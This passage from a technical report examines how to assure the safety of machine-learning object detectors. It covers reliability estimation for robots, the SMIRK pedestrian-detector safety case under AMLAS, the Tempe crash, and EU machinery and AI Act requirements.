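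Several features of the method could push the estimate down. The autoencoder may smooth away the odd handwriting that causes mistakes, and the weights favour typical digits. For MNIST, the researchers sampled 70,000 cells, the number of training and test images combined, so most of the cells probably come from images the network had trained on. Noise pushes the estimate up. The normally trained photograph network is very sensitive to it, and 42% of the random variations led to an error in the one photograph that Dong and colleagues examine individually.

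Dong and colleagues see the difference between the columns as an advantage. They consider the estimate more informative than the test error alone because reliability depends on both how well a network generalises to new data and how well it withstands small changes. This fairly describes what the model measures, but a safety case needs the frequency of errors in operation, and small changes affect that frequency only to the extent that they occur in operation.

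On the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated probability of misclassification by more than two thirds. A team that relied on the model would therefore replace the original network, even though the test error favours keeping it. The model assumes that all small combinations of pixel changes are equally likely, but changes in lighting or water shift many pixels together. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real variations may follow other distributions, and that a safety case would have to justify its choice of distribution.

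The upper limits for the three sets of points also look wrong. Each printed limit equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the printed variance, but the formula requires the square root of the variance. Taking the square root gives 0.88% for the demonstration instead of the printed 0.49%, and 1.6% for the sparse points instead of 0.83%. If the printed variances are actually standard deviations, the printed limits are correct. Even the higher limits are well below the test errors of 1.80% and 8.00%.

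A further check used a medical model that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from 11 inputs. The estimate agreed with plain random sampling with 100,000 samples. This supports the calculation within cells, but it can't confirm that the profile or the labels are right, since those come from outside the calculation.

### Results on the two robots

On test images from the simulated vehicle, the normally trained detector had a mAP of 0.917 and the adversarially trained one had a mAP of 0.854. Dong and colleagues plot the estimated probability of misclassification against the number of sampled cells, and report that adversarial training reduced it. They don't compare this probability with a required value because the hazard analysis didn't produce one.

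The improvement is an average over six objects. For one of them, the docking cage, adversarial training lowered the average precision from 0.911 to 0.715, more than for any other object. Safe docking is one of the mission's four goals, and a fault tree for docking needs the error rate for the cage, not an average. The model could supply separate rates, because Dong and colleagues designed it to handle particular kinds of misclassification as well as misclassification overall.

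The ground robot, a Jackal, had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mean average precision on test images from 0.988 to 0.801, and its average precision for the one-way sign from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues take the results as a warning that adversarial training can harm reliability if it lowers accuracy too much.

The assessment covers only part of what either detector does. Before estimating the cell size for the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one kind of object, so the result provides little evidence about scenes such as an oil barrel in front of a pipe. They also divide object detection into four functions: classifying an object when it first appears, locating it, doing so in time, and tracking it afterwards. Only the first has a reliability model, so the assessment leaves out errors such as placing a correctly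 labelled pipe a metre too far away, which could cause the vehicle to hit it.

### Testing the assumptions

The model requires each cell to have one right answer. Dong and colleagues base this on earlier work which found that, in several image datasets, images of different classes were well separated in pixel values. The measured distance between classes is an overestimate because it is the smallest in the data collected so far, and new images can reduce it but not increase it. The dense set of points had a measured distance of 0.0020, less than half that of the sparse set. Murky water should also reduce the distance, because a gas tank and a gas canister look more alike when less of them is visible. In the example of the orange shape behind the plastic curtain, identical images had different right answers, so the distance is zero and no cell is small enough to have only one. Dong and colleagues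 recommend remeasuring the distance as labelled data accumulate and redividing the cells if it has changed much.

Cells without data are a bigger problem. If the network labels every variation of a gas tank in such a cell as an oil barrel, the majority vote sets "oil barrel" as the correct label, and the estimated chance of error is zero when it is really 100%. The model assumes that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which can be false in unfamiliar surroundings. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and suggest asking people to label the doubtful regions. The version for images avoids the vote by using only cells around recorded images, but it provides no evidence about unrecorded scenes.

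The model also requires the operational profile. Developers often collect roughly equal numbers of images of each class, but a vehicle might pass pipes all day and see its docking cage once per mission. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data using expert judgement, records from similar products or simulation. The vehicle could also update the profile from its camera images during operation, with software that detects sudden changes. This is feasible because the images don't need labels. However, the updated profile can show only that murky scenes have become more common, so the team still has to find out how the detector performs in them.

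The variance formula treats the cells' estimates as independent, although neighbouring cells are likely to share errors. If 62,500 equally important cells all shared the same error, the standard deviation of the total would be 250 times what the formula gives. The researchers concede that this assumption is hard to justify in practice, and adopt it largely to keep the mathematics manageable. For images, they also leave out the uncertainty in each cell's profile and error rate, and count only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of cells.

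Computing time is less of an obstacle. Each cell took 0.43 seconds for digits and 6.74 seconds for the small photographs. If the program handled them one at a time, the 70,000 cells for digits would take about eight hours and the 25,000 for photographs about two days, so a team could repeat the run for each new version of a detector. The method is limited for images because such a sample covers only a small part of the input space.

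### Refinements and the missing trial in water

The first version of the model, from June 2021, had only simplified case studies. Dong and colleagues added the sampling method for images, the two robots, and the medical example. *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* accepted the extended paper.

In a companion proposal, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the operational profile to guide the search for errors. They argue that searches for adversarial examples waste effort on images that are unrealistic or that the system will hardly ever encounter, and outline a method that looks for errors likely to occur in use. For example, in the three cells above, halving the error rate for the docking cage would lower the total probability of misclassification by 0.0025, while removing every error on pipes in clear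 water would lower it by only 0.0007.

Dong and colleagues also planned to repeat the underwater study with a real vehicle in a physical wave tank, where they could make waves and change the lighting. That trial could use the simple bound alongside the cells. If the vehicle completed 50 missions, passed six objects on each and classified all 300 correctly when they first appeared, the upper bound would be about 1%. This is ten times the limit set in the fault tree, and it would apply only to conditions like those in the tank. However, it would not depend on an autoencoder, a cell size or the network's own votes.

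## A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

A measured error rate becomes part of a safety argument only when someone states which claim it supports and what else must be true for that claim to hold. Companies rarely publish such arguments in full, so the example here comes from a research project. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues present SMIRK, an emergency braking function for cars. They released its code, 185 GB of image data and a complete safety case for its pedestrian detector.

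SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. A simulated radar tracks whatever is ahead of the car. When a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a detector from the same family as those on the robot arm and the underwater vehicle. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the detected figure resembles the training data, and a few rules check that it is physically plausible, for example that it isn't floating in the air. If the figure passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

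The operational design domain is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Even so, the safety case consists of 34 documents, datasets and test reports.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Those 34 items come from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Each stage produces evidence, which the developers insert into a ready-made argument pattern.

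| Stage | What the developers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Turn those requirements into measurable limits | The limits, and a review or simulation that supports them |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect data for development, internal tests and verification | Data requirements, three separate datasets and checks on them |
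| 4. Learning | Train candidate networks and choose one | A log of design decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test the network on unseen data | Verification results and a justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | Test the network inside the whole system and plan how to monitor it | Integration test results and a log of known errors or assumptions |

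The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram whose boxes contain claims, the evidence for them, and the context and assumptions they depend on. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim depends on the stated assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system identified those requirements correctly. AMLAS therefore doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues expect the acceptable level to come from domain experts, regulation or a comparison with an existing system.

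### From a hazard to a 7% limit

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe, but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

One system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split it in two for the learned component, which must identify pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away and must reject input that doesn't resemble the training data. They then set numerical limits. For example, the detector may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres, and it must detect them correctly in at least 93% of images within 80 metres.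 (At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds.)

These numbers are the weakest part of the safety case. Borg and colleagues adapted most of them from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings, and took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They report validating that figure for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. This shows that the detector can reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe. The hazard analysis rated the risks in words, so no calculation connects either limit to an acceptable rate of collisions.

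### Requirements for the data

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties. The table gives an example of each from SMIRK.

| Property | Example of a requirement | How Borg and colleagues checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image shows a road from the car's point of view | Code reviews and inspection of a sample |
| Completeness | The data include all types of pedestrian in the domain, at distances of 10 to 100 metres | Plots of distances, positions and sizes |
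| Accuracy | A box around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger than necessary | The simulator draws the boxes, and the researchers inspected a sample |
| Balance | The data represent genders and ages fairly | Comparison with Swedish accident statistics |

A simulator makes it easy to meet such requirements systematically. Borg and colleagues sent eight human figures through 616 scripted scenarios each, varying speed, direction and distance. They also sent five plain shapes, such as a cone and a cube, through 20 scenarios each to test whether SMIRK would brake for them. The human figures were one child, four men and three women, a mix close to that of pedestrians killed in Swedish traffic, but with extra women to reduce gender bias.

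The simulated data still have gaps. The completeness requirements include pedestrians who stand still, but every scripted figure moves at 1 to 4 metres per second. The simulator has only one child, a boy, and all its road workers are men. Nothing appears in the background unless a script puts it there, so the training data contained very little that the detector had to learn to ignore. Borg and colleagues consider this a particular limitation of simulated training data.

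The development and verification datasets share no human figures. The development data contain two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, while the verification data contain a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. This makes the test stricter, because the detector has to find people who were not in the development data. However, the 208,884 verification images come from 1,888 scripted runs and show only three people and two shapes, so they are weak evidence about pedestrians in general.

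### Results on the verification data

Engineers from a partner company that took no part in developing the network led the verification. The table shows the results with and without the out-of-distribution monitor.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
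| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, below the limit of 50 cm. The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, but adding the monitor brought them within it. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the monitor meets every requirement.

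That conclusion is wrong for the last row under the written requirement. The requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. The test used a limit of 3%, and Borg and colleagues don't explain the change. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so SMIRK passed the test but did not meet the requirement.

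The first row gives correct detections as a percentage of all images, including some without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Among images that contain a pedestrian, recall within 80 metres was 99.9% without the monitor and 98.0% with it.

### The monitor and the road worker

The monitor is an autoencoder that learned to compress and rebuild images of the three development figures, so it should rebuild similar figures well and unfamiliar objects badly. SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels exceeds 0.004.

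Suppose an image had four pixels with values of 0.90, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.20, and the autoencoder rebuilt them as 0.85, 0.15, 0.75 and 0.20. Three of the squared differences would be 0.0025 and the fourth would be 0, so their mean would be 0.0019 and SMIRK would accept the detection. If an image of a cone had values of 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10, and the autoencoder rebuilt them as 0.80, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10, the mean would be 0.0056 and SMIRK would not brake.

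When Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole image, large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog stood out, but the background obscured the differences between pedestrians and shapes. They now give it only the contents of the detected box, stretched to standard dimensions. At close range, the monitor could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders, so they switch it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

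This monitor can prevent ghost braking but not missed pedestrians, because it runs only after YOLOv5 has detected someone and leaves the braking to the driver when anything is unfamiliar. On the verification data, it rejected all the plain shapes and cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised misses from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for every false positive removed. The trade may be justified, since a driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. However, Borg and colleagues don't state how many extra misses they would accept to prevent one false alarm.

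The results by subgroup show who bears the cost.

| Subgroup, all distances | Images with a pedestrian | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Anyone touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Borg and colleagues label the first two subgroups "female" and "male", but each contains a single figure, so comparing them compares their outfits as much as their genders. They describe the child as the most troublesome subgroup, but show that 4,035 of the 4,329 misses occurred more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply. Within 50 metres, the miss rate for the child was only 0.81%.

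They don't report the same check for the road worker, but his miss rate can be estimated from their numbers. He accounts for at least 2,591 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres. Because every pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, he should also account for about a third of the 87,012 images with a pedestrian at that range. His miss rate is therefore about 9%, which is above the 7% limit. The safety case links that limit to a single data requirement, that the data include all types of pedestrian. The average of 3.2% hides the detector's failure to meet the limit for one of those types.

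A likely cause is that the autoencoder's training data contained no work clothes. The autoencoder can't distinguish an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object, and people on real roads wear many more kinds of clothing than those in this simulator. Adding a road worker to the training data would probably help in this case, but another unfamiliar outfit could cause the same problem.

SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the monitor rejects in one image stays rejected in all later ones. A single false rejection can disable emergency braking for the rest of the encounter. A safety case for SMIRK should therefore report both the share of images and the share of encounters that contain at least one rejection.

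### Tests of the whole system

Borg and colleagues then ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with plain shapes, and repeated them with the settings randomly changed by up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it began braking at the first image in which a collision was less than four seconds away.

Two of those scenarios ended in a collision but still count as passes, because the requirement is to brake, not to stop in time. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and its speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. At a closing speed of about 19 metres per second, SMIRK had roughly one second to brake. Full braking on dry asphalt should reduce a car's speed by 7 or 8 metres per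 second in that time, so the brakes seem to have had almost no effect before impact, which Borg and colleagues don't explain.

The road worker appeared in four of the scenarios and their four variants, and SMIRK braked every time. But if the monitor rejected him in 9% of encounters, SMIRK would still brake in all eight runs 47% of the time, so eight runs are too few to rule out the problem found in the image tests.

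Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. All pedestrians share one simulated radar signature and all shapes share another, so a more realistic radar might change the results. They did not analyse how the safety case would apply to a real car, where several assistance systems would also work together. Because industry partners feared liability, the project largely removed the record of which partner contributed what. The researchers accept this as a threat to the study's validity. An outside assessor would normally want that record to verify that the testers were independent.

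### A stop-sign detector and other uses of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the York researchers' method with a stop-sign detector, whose requirements are based more closely on how the car uses the detections. The researchers suggest starting with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable for a careful human driver. The number of signs on the route, the camera's frame rate, and the car's speed and braking distance then determine how many frames the detector must get right.

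In their example, it must detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They give no calculation for these illustrative figures, but their reasoning at least describes the calculation missing from SMIRK's 93% and 7%.

In the example's next step, which is less convincing, Paterson and colleagues combine the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A detector that found 90% of the signs without any false positives, and never found the other 10%, would have an average precision of 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues do state that developers must justify the threshold by showing that the original requirements hold. SMIRK sets separate limits for misses and false positives at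 a fixed confidence threshold, which is safer and easier to check.

The stop-sign example covers a much wider domain than SMIRK. Its detector must handle four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. Paterson and colleagues also want verification data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. SMIRK's verification images come from the same scripts as its training images, so they test the detector on new people under the same kinds of conditions as in training.

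Paterson and colleagues list several applications of AMLAS. Besides SMIRK, these include a wildfire alert system, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, and software that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. Clinical use of the prostate cancer software revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers had to revisit their hazard analysis, which comes before AMLAS and supplies the safety requirements for its first stage.

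These cases show that developers in several fields can follow the method and that it can uncover problems. Paterson and colleagues list three open questions, all of which arose with SMIRK: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid during use.

### From a detector to a vehicle

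Even if SMIRK's detector had met every limit, its safety case would still need an argument that those limits keep pedestrians safe. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that earlier work lacked this kind of argument. They cite a template that has one sample claim about a vehicle's crashes per million miles and another about the percentage of images in which a detector identifies traffic lights, but has no argument connecting them.

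Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies one. It starts from a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash, then divides that limit among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and the detector misses an oncoming vehicle for long enough that the car begins to turn. In that situation, missing the vehicle in a single frame might be harmless, as might missing a distant vehicle in any number of frames.

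In simplified form, the calculation is

crash rate = Σ (rate of the situation) × (chance of the error sequence) × (chance of a crash given both)

Suppose that twice per million kilometres, a pedestrian steps in front of a car and the driver fails to brake. In 90% of these cases the light is good, and the detector misses the pedestrian until it is too late to brake 0.1% of the time. In the other 10% the sun is low, and the detector fails in this way 5% of the time. The overall chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. If 80% of these failures lead to a crash, the rate is 2 × 0.0059 × 0.8 = 0.0094 crashes per million kilometres, or about one in 106 million kilometres. About 85% of these crashes happen in low sun, so the detector needs more testing in those conditions.

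This calculation uses the rate of error sequences, which depends on how the misses are distributed. At a miss rate of 3% per image, the chance of five misses in a row is about 1 in 41 million if the misses are independent, but close to 3% if they always come in long runs. SMIRK's limit on sequences of five images addresses this problem, and is the requirement that SMIRK did not meet as written.

ISCaP requires much more knowledge than AMLAS alone. The team must find all the hazardous patterns, estimate how often each situation arises, and show that the rest of the vehicle works as designed. For rare situations, these estimates may be little better than guesses. But with the template, readers can see where the guesses are, which they can't do when a team takes a limit of 7% from another project.

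### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why the link matters. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck a woman at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and lit by street lights.

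The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. But it never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB account quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reports that its label for her switched between "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "other", although the "pedestrian" label is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's wording.

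*Blind Spot*, a newsletter article about the investigation, explains that the system restarted its tracking each time its label for the pedestrian changed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it classed as a stationary object. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

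At 40 miles per hour, the car was then about 21 metres away, slightly less than the 23 metres it would have needed to stop under hard braking. But Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, *Blind Spot* reports, so the car only began to slow gradually. It alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been watching a video on a mobile device, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports.

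A test that checked only whether the system detected the pedestrian would have counted this as a success, since a vehicle at 40 miles per hour travels 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. The hazard came from changing labels combined with a tracker that discarded its history. Testing single images could not have revealed it, because the tracker is separate software. SMIRK has only one class, so it can't switch labels, but its rule about anomalies also lets one bad image affect all the later ones.

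The crash also undermines an assumption in SMIRK's hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, and their monitor relies on the driver whenever it rejects a detection. In Tempe the human backup failed at the same moment as the software. A safety case that relies on the driver needs evidence of how often drivers of such cars intervene in time.

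Uber claimed to the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At the time of the crash, the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). A written safety case might not have prevented the crash, but it would have required someone to justify disabling emergency braking and relying on one operator.

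### Defeaters for a coverage claim

Safety engineers can look for such weaknesses by writing defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. The team records each defeater next to the claim and must answer it with evidence, narrow the claim or leave the doubt visible to an assessor. Salay and colleagues note that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) emphasises this technique.

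The 25 pedestrian scenarios in SMIRK's safety case were selected from 2,430 possible combinations of appearance, position, distance, direction and speeds. Borg and colleagues state that the selection covers every pair of values. However, six appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them, so 25 scenarios can't cover them all. The published list covers 21 of the 30. The road worker, for instance, never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it. Some pairs may have been impossible to turn into a collision course, but the safety case doesn't list any exclusions. A simple defeater, such as "the tool may not have generated every pair", would have led someone to count the pairs.

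For the warehouse vehicle, a team might claim that its test set is adequate because coverage is high, and cite a k-multisection neuron coverage of 85%. Two defeaters apply directly:

- The score could be just as high if the test set contained no people in the dim aisles, because it counts ranges of neuron outputs and not the conditions in which people appear.
- The score may be high only because the test set is large, and among test sets of the same size, those with higher coverage may not expose more missed people.

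The team could answer the first question by counting the people in its images for each combination of lighting, distance and obstruction in the operational design domain. Those counts would then support the claim better than the neuron score does. To answer the second, the team would need labelled data from other sites. It could draw many test sets of, say, 500 images each and check whether those with higher coverage contain more distinct kinds of missed detection. None of the studies of neuron coverage, DeepKnowledge or TEASMA described earlier did this at a second site.

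### Whether to admit adequacy signals as evidence

The argument for admitting them starts with AMLAS's verification stage, which requires a claim that the test data are sufficient to verify what the safety requirement is meant to achieve. Good test results can't support that claim, because a detector can score 99% on an easy test set. A signal computed from the data and the network is repeatable, usually needs no labels and may point to a gap the developers didn't think of. SMIRK's developers chose their subgroups by considering the technology and fairness, and a measure of how differently the network responds to each figure might have drawn attention to the road worker.

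Low neuron coverage scores are also more informative than high ones, because an unusually low score can be a sign that a batch of images lacks variety. Trusting a misleadingly high score could put an inadequately tested detector into service, which is worse than collecting some extra data after a false alarm.

The argument against admitting high scores as evidence is stronger. A tester can change many of them by adjusting a threshold or the number of neurons, and they tend to rise with the number of images. Their connection to missed people in a new domain is unproven. They can also make a weak argument look quantitative. An assessor who sees 85% may not ask what the other 15% is, or whether the 85% includes anyone in the dim aisles. If a safety case requires a minimum score, developers have a reason to add images that raise it instead of images that are likely to reveal failures.

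A safety case should therefore use a low score as a defeater against the claim that the test data are sufficient, and give a high score no weight until the team has shown that the score predicts failures at other sites. Unlike the score, counts of named conditions are something a person can compare with the hazard analysis. If the hazard is a person standing in the glare of the loading door, a table with no such images is direct evidence that the test set is incomplete. Adding such images lets the team measure how often the detector misses people there, and the claim that the vehicle is safe near the door depends on that measurement.

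## What machinery law and safety standards ask of a learned safety function

A company with a well-tested detector and a finished safety case must still satisfy the law before it can sell its robot. For a warehouse vehicle, the main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It does not cover cars, which have their own approval rules.

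Suppose the vehicle stops when its camera network detects a person, and nothing else on board would stop it. Before the sale, the maker has to:

1. Assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimate how severe and how probable each injury is.
2. Design the vehicle to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation.
3. Write the technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years.
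4. Complete a conformity assessment, which for some products requires a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has authorised.
5. Sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

The essential requirements set no accuracy figure. One of them is that errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, which, taken literally, would rule out any detector that ever misses a person. However, Annex III also provides that if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. The maker therefore has to argue that its detector is as good as current technology allows, which does not establish that it is good enough.

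Other requirements would help an investigator after an accident. The vehicle must log each version of its safety software installed after the sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. If the vehicle is autonomous and has "self-evolving" behaviour, it must also record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year. Authorities can request the source code or programming logic, but the Machinery Regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, which hardly describes a network's weights. Reading the weights wouldn't explain why the network failed to detect someone.

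The rules on later changes fit retraining poorly. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new guards, new protective devices, or extra measures for stability or strength. If a warehouse operator retrains the network and it begins to miss people in dim aisles, the risk has increased. But the remedy may be more training, so the change might not meet the definition.

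### When a notified body has to assess the network

Annex I of the regulation lists the products that face stricter assessment. Part A includes safety components that perform their safety function through machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, outside assessment is compulsory for everything in Part A. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whether or not they use machine learning.

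A maker of a Part B product can assess the product itself only if it follows harmonised standards, or equivalent European Commission specifications, that are specific to that kind of product and cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives products that follow it a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has published its reference. The result depends on how the network is placed on the market.

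| How the network is sold | If it counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, as a person-detection device | A notified body must assess it | A notified body must assess it unless suitable harmonised standards or specifications cover everything |
| Built into the vehicle by its maker | A notified body must assess that system, but not the rest of the vehicle | The maker can assess it alone |

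The bottom right cell follows from the definition of a safety component, which covers only components placed on the market independently. The definition therefore excludes a network that the vehicle's maker trains and installs itself, and an ordinary warehouse vehicle is not on either list. So the same network could need an outside assessor if a supplier sold it as a separate unit, but not if the vehicle's maker developed it.

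### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

Most perception networks stop learning before they go on sale. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network with frozen weights belongs in Part A.

Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training, and how a network evolves during training affects how it later operates. On this reading, most machine learning components in safety functions would need the stricter assessment. Intertek sells testing and certification services, so it would benefit from this reading, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

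The regulation's wording, however, favours the view that a frozen network is not self-evolving. Annex III requires the risk assessment to include hazards that could arise during the product's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network does not evolve after it goes on sale. The word "self-evolving" would also be unnecessary if it applied to all machine learning.

However, the purpose of the list supports Intertek's reading. The regulation places a product type in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for the technology. Both conditions plausibly hold for a frozen person detector. The narrow reading would also leave few products in the category, because Annex III prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules where this could lead to a hazard.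 A person detector that kept adjusting its weights during use would have trouble meeting that requirement.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but a cautious maker would still use a notified body. An unnecessary assessment wastes time and money, but a maker that wrongly omits one has declared conformity without following the required procedure.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes separate duties on high-risk systems. A network is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I and must undergo third-party assessment. The duties include managing risks, keeping logs and enabling human oversight. Training and test data must be sufficiently representative and suit the setting in which the system will operate. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, which the Act requires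 to be "appropriate" without giving a number.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties through the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than before, and from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Products under Section A must comply with the AI Act directly, but only a few of its articles apply to those under Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the move takes AI in machinery out of the Act's technical obligations and leaves it to the machinery rules.

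The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's duties, provide a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028. A vehicle sold in March 2027 would therefore have to meet only the existing machinery requirements, while one sold in September 2028 would also have to meet the new ones, including some version of the rules on representative data.

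During the transition, a maker can gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards written for the AI Act, until equivalent machinery standards exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime and to limit liability by taking account of the state of science and technology. Under that advice, a maker should know the published evidence on distribution shift even though no machinery standard requires it.

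Industry welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, claims that avoiding double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. This figure is an upper limit from an interested party, and the actual saving will depend on how demanding the Commission's new requirements are.

The dispute over "self-evolving", which is undefined, also affects whether a network in a product is high-risk, because it is high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen network built into a vehicle is not self-evolving, the vehicle does not require that assessment. The network would then not be high-risk, and the requirements due in 2028, including the rules on test data, would not apply to it, even though it is the only system that stops the vehicle for people.

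The Omnibus also lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery before it goes on sale, but they must first adopt a framework with detailed requirements for the tests. With such permission, a maker could measure recall in a working warehouse.

### What the standards require as evidence

The law leaves most technical detail to standards. The table covers those most relevant to a learned safety function.

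| Standard | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | International standard, revised in 2025 | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them |
| ISO 3691-4 | International standard, revised in 2023 | Driverless industrial trucks, including warehouse vehicles |
| ISO 13849-1 | International standard, revised in 2023 | Safety-related parts of a machine's control system |
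| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report from 2024, guidance only | Functional safety and AI in any industry |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Still a draft in 2025 | Requirements and guidance that build on TR 5469 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification from 2024 | AI in road vehicles |

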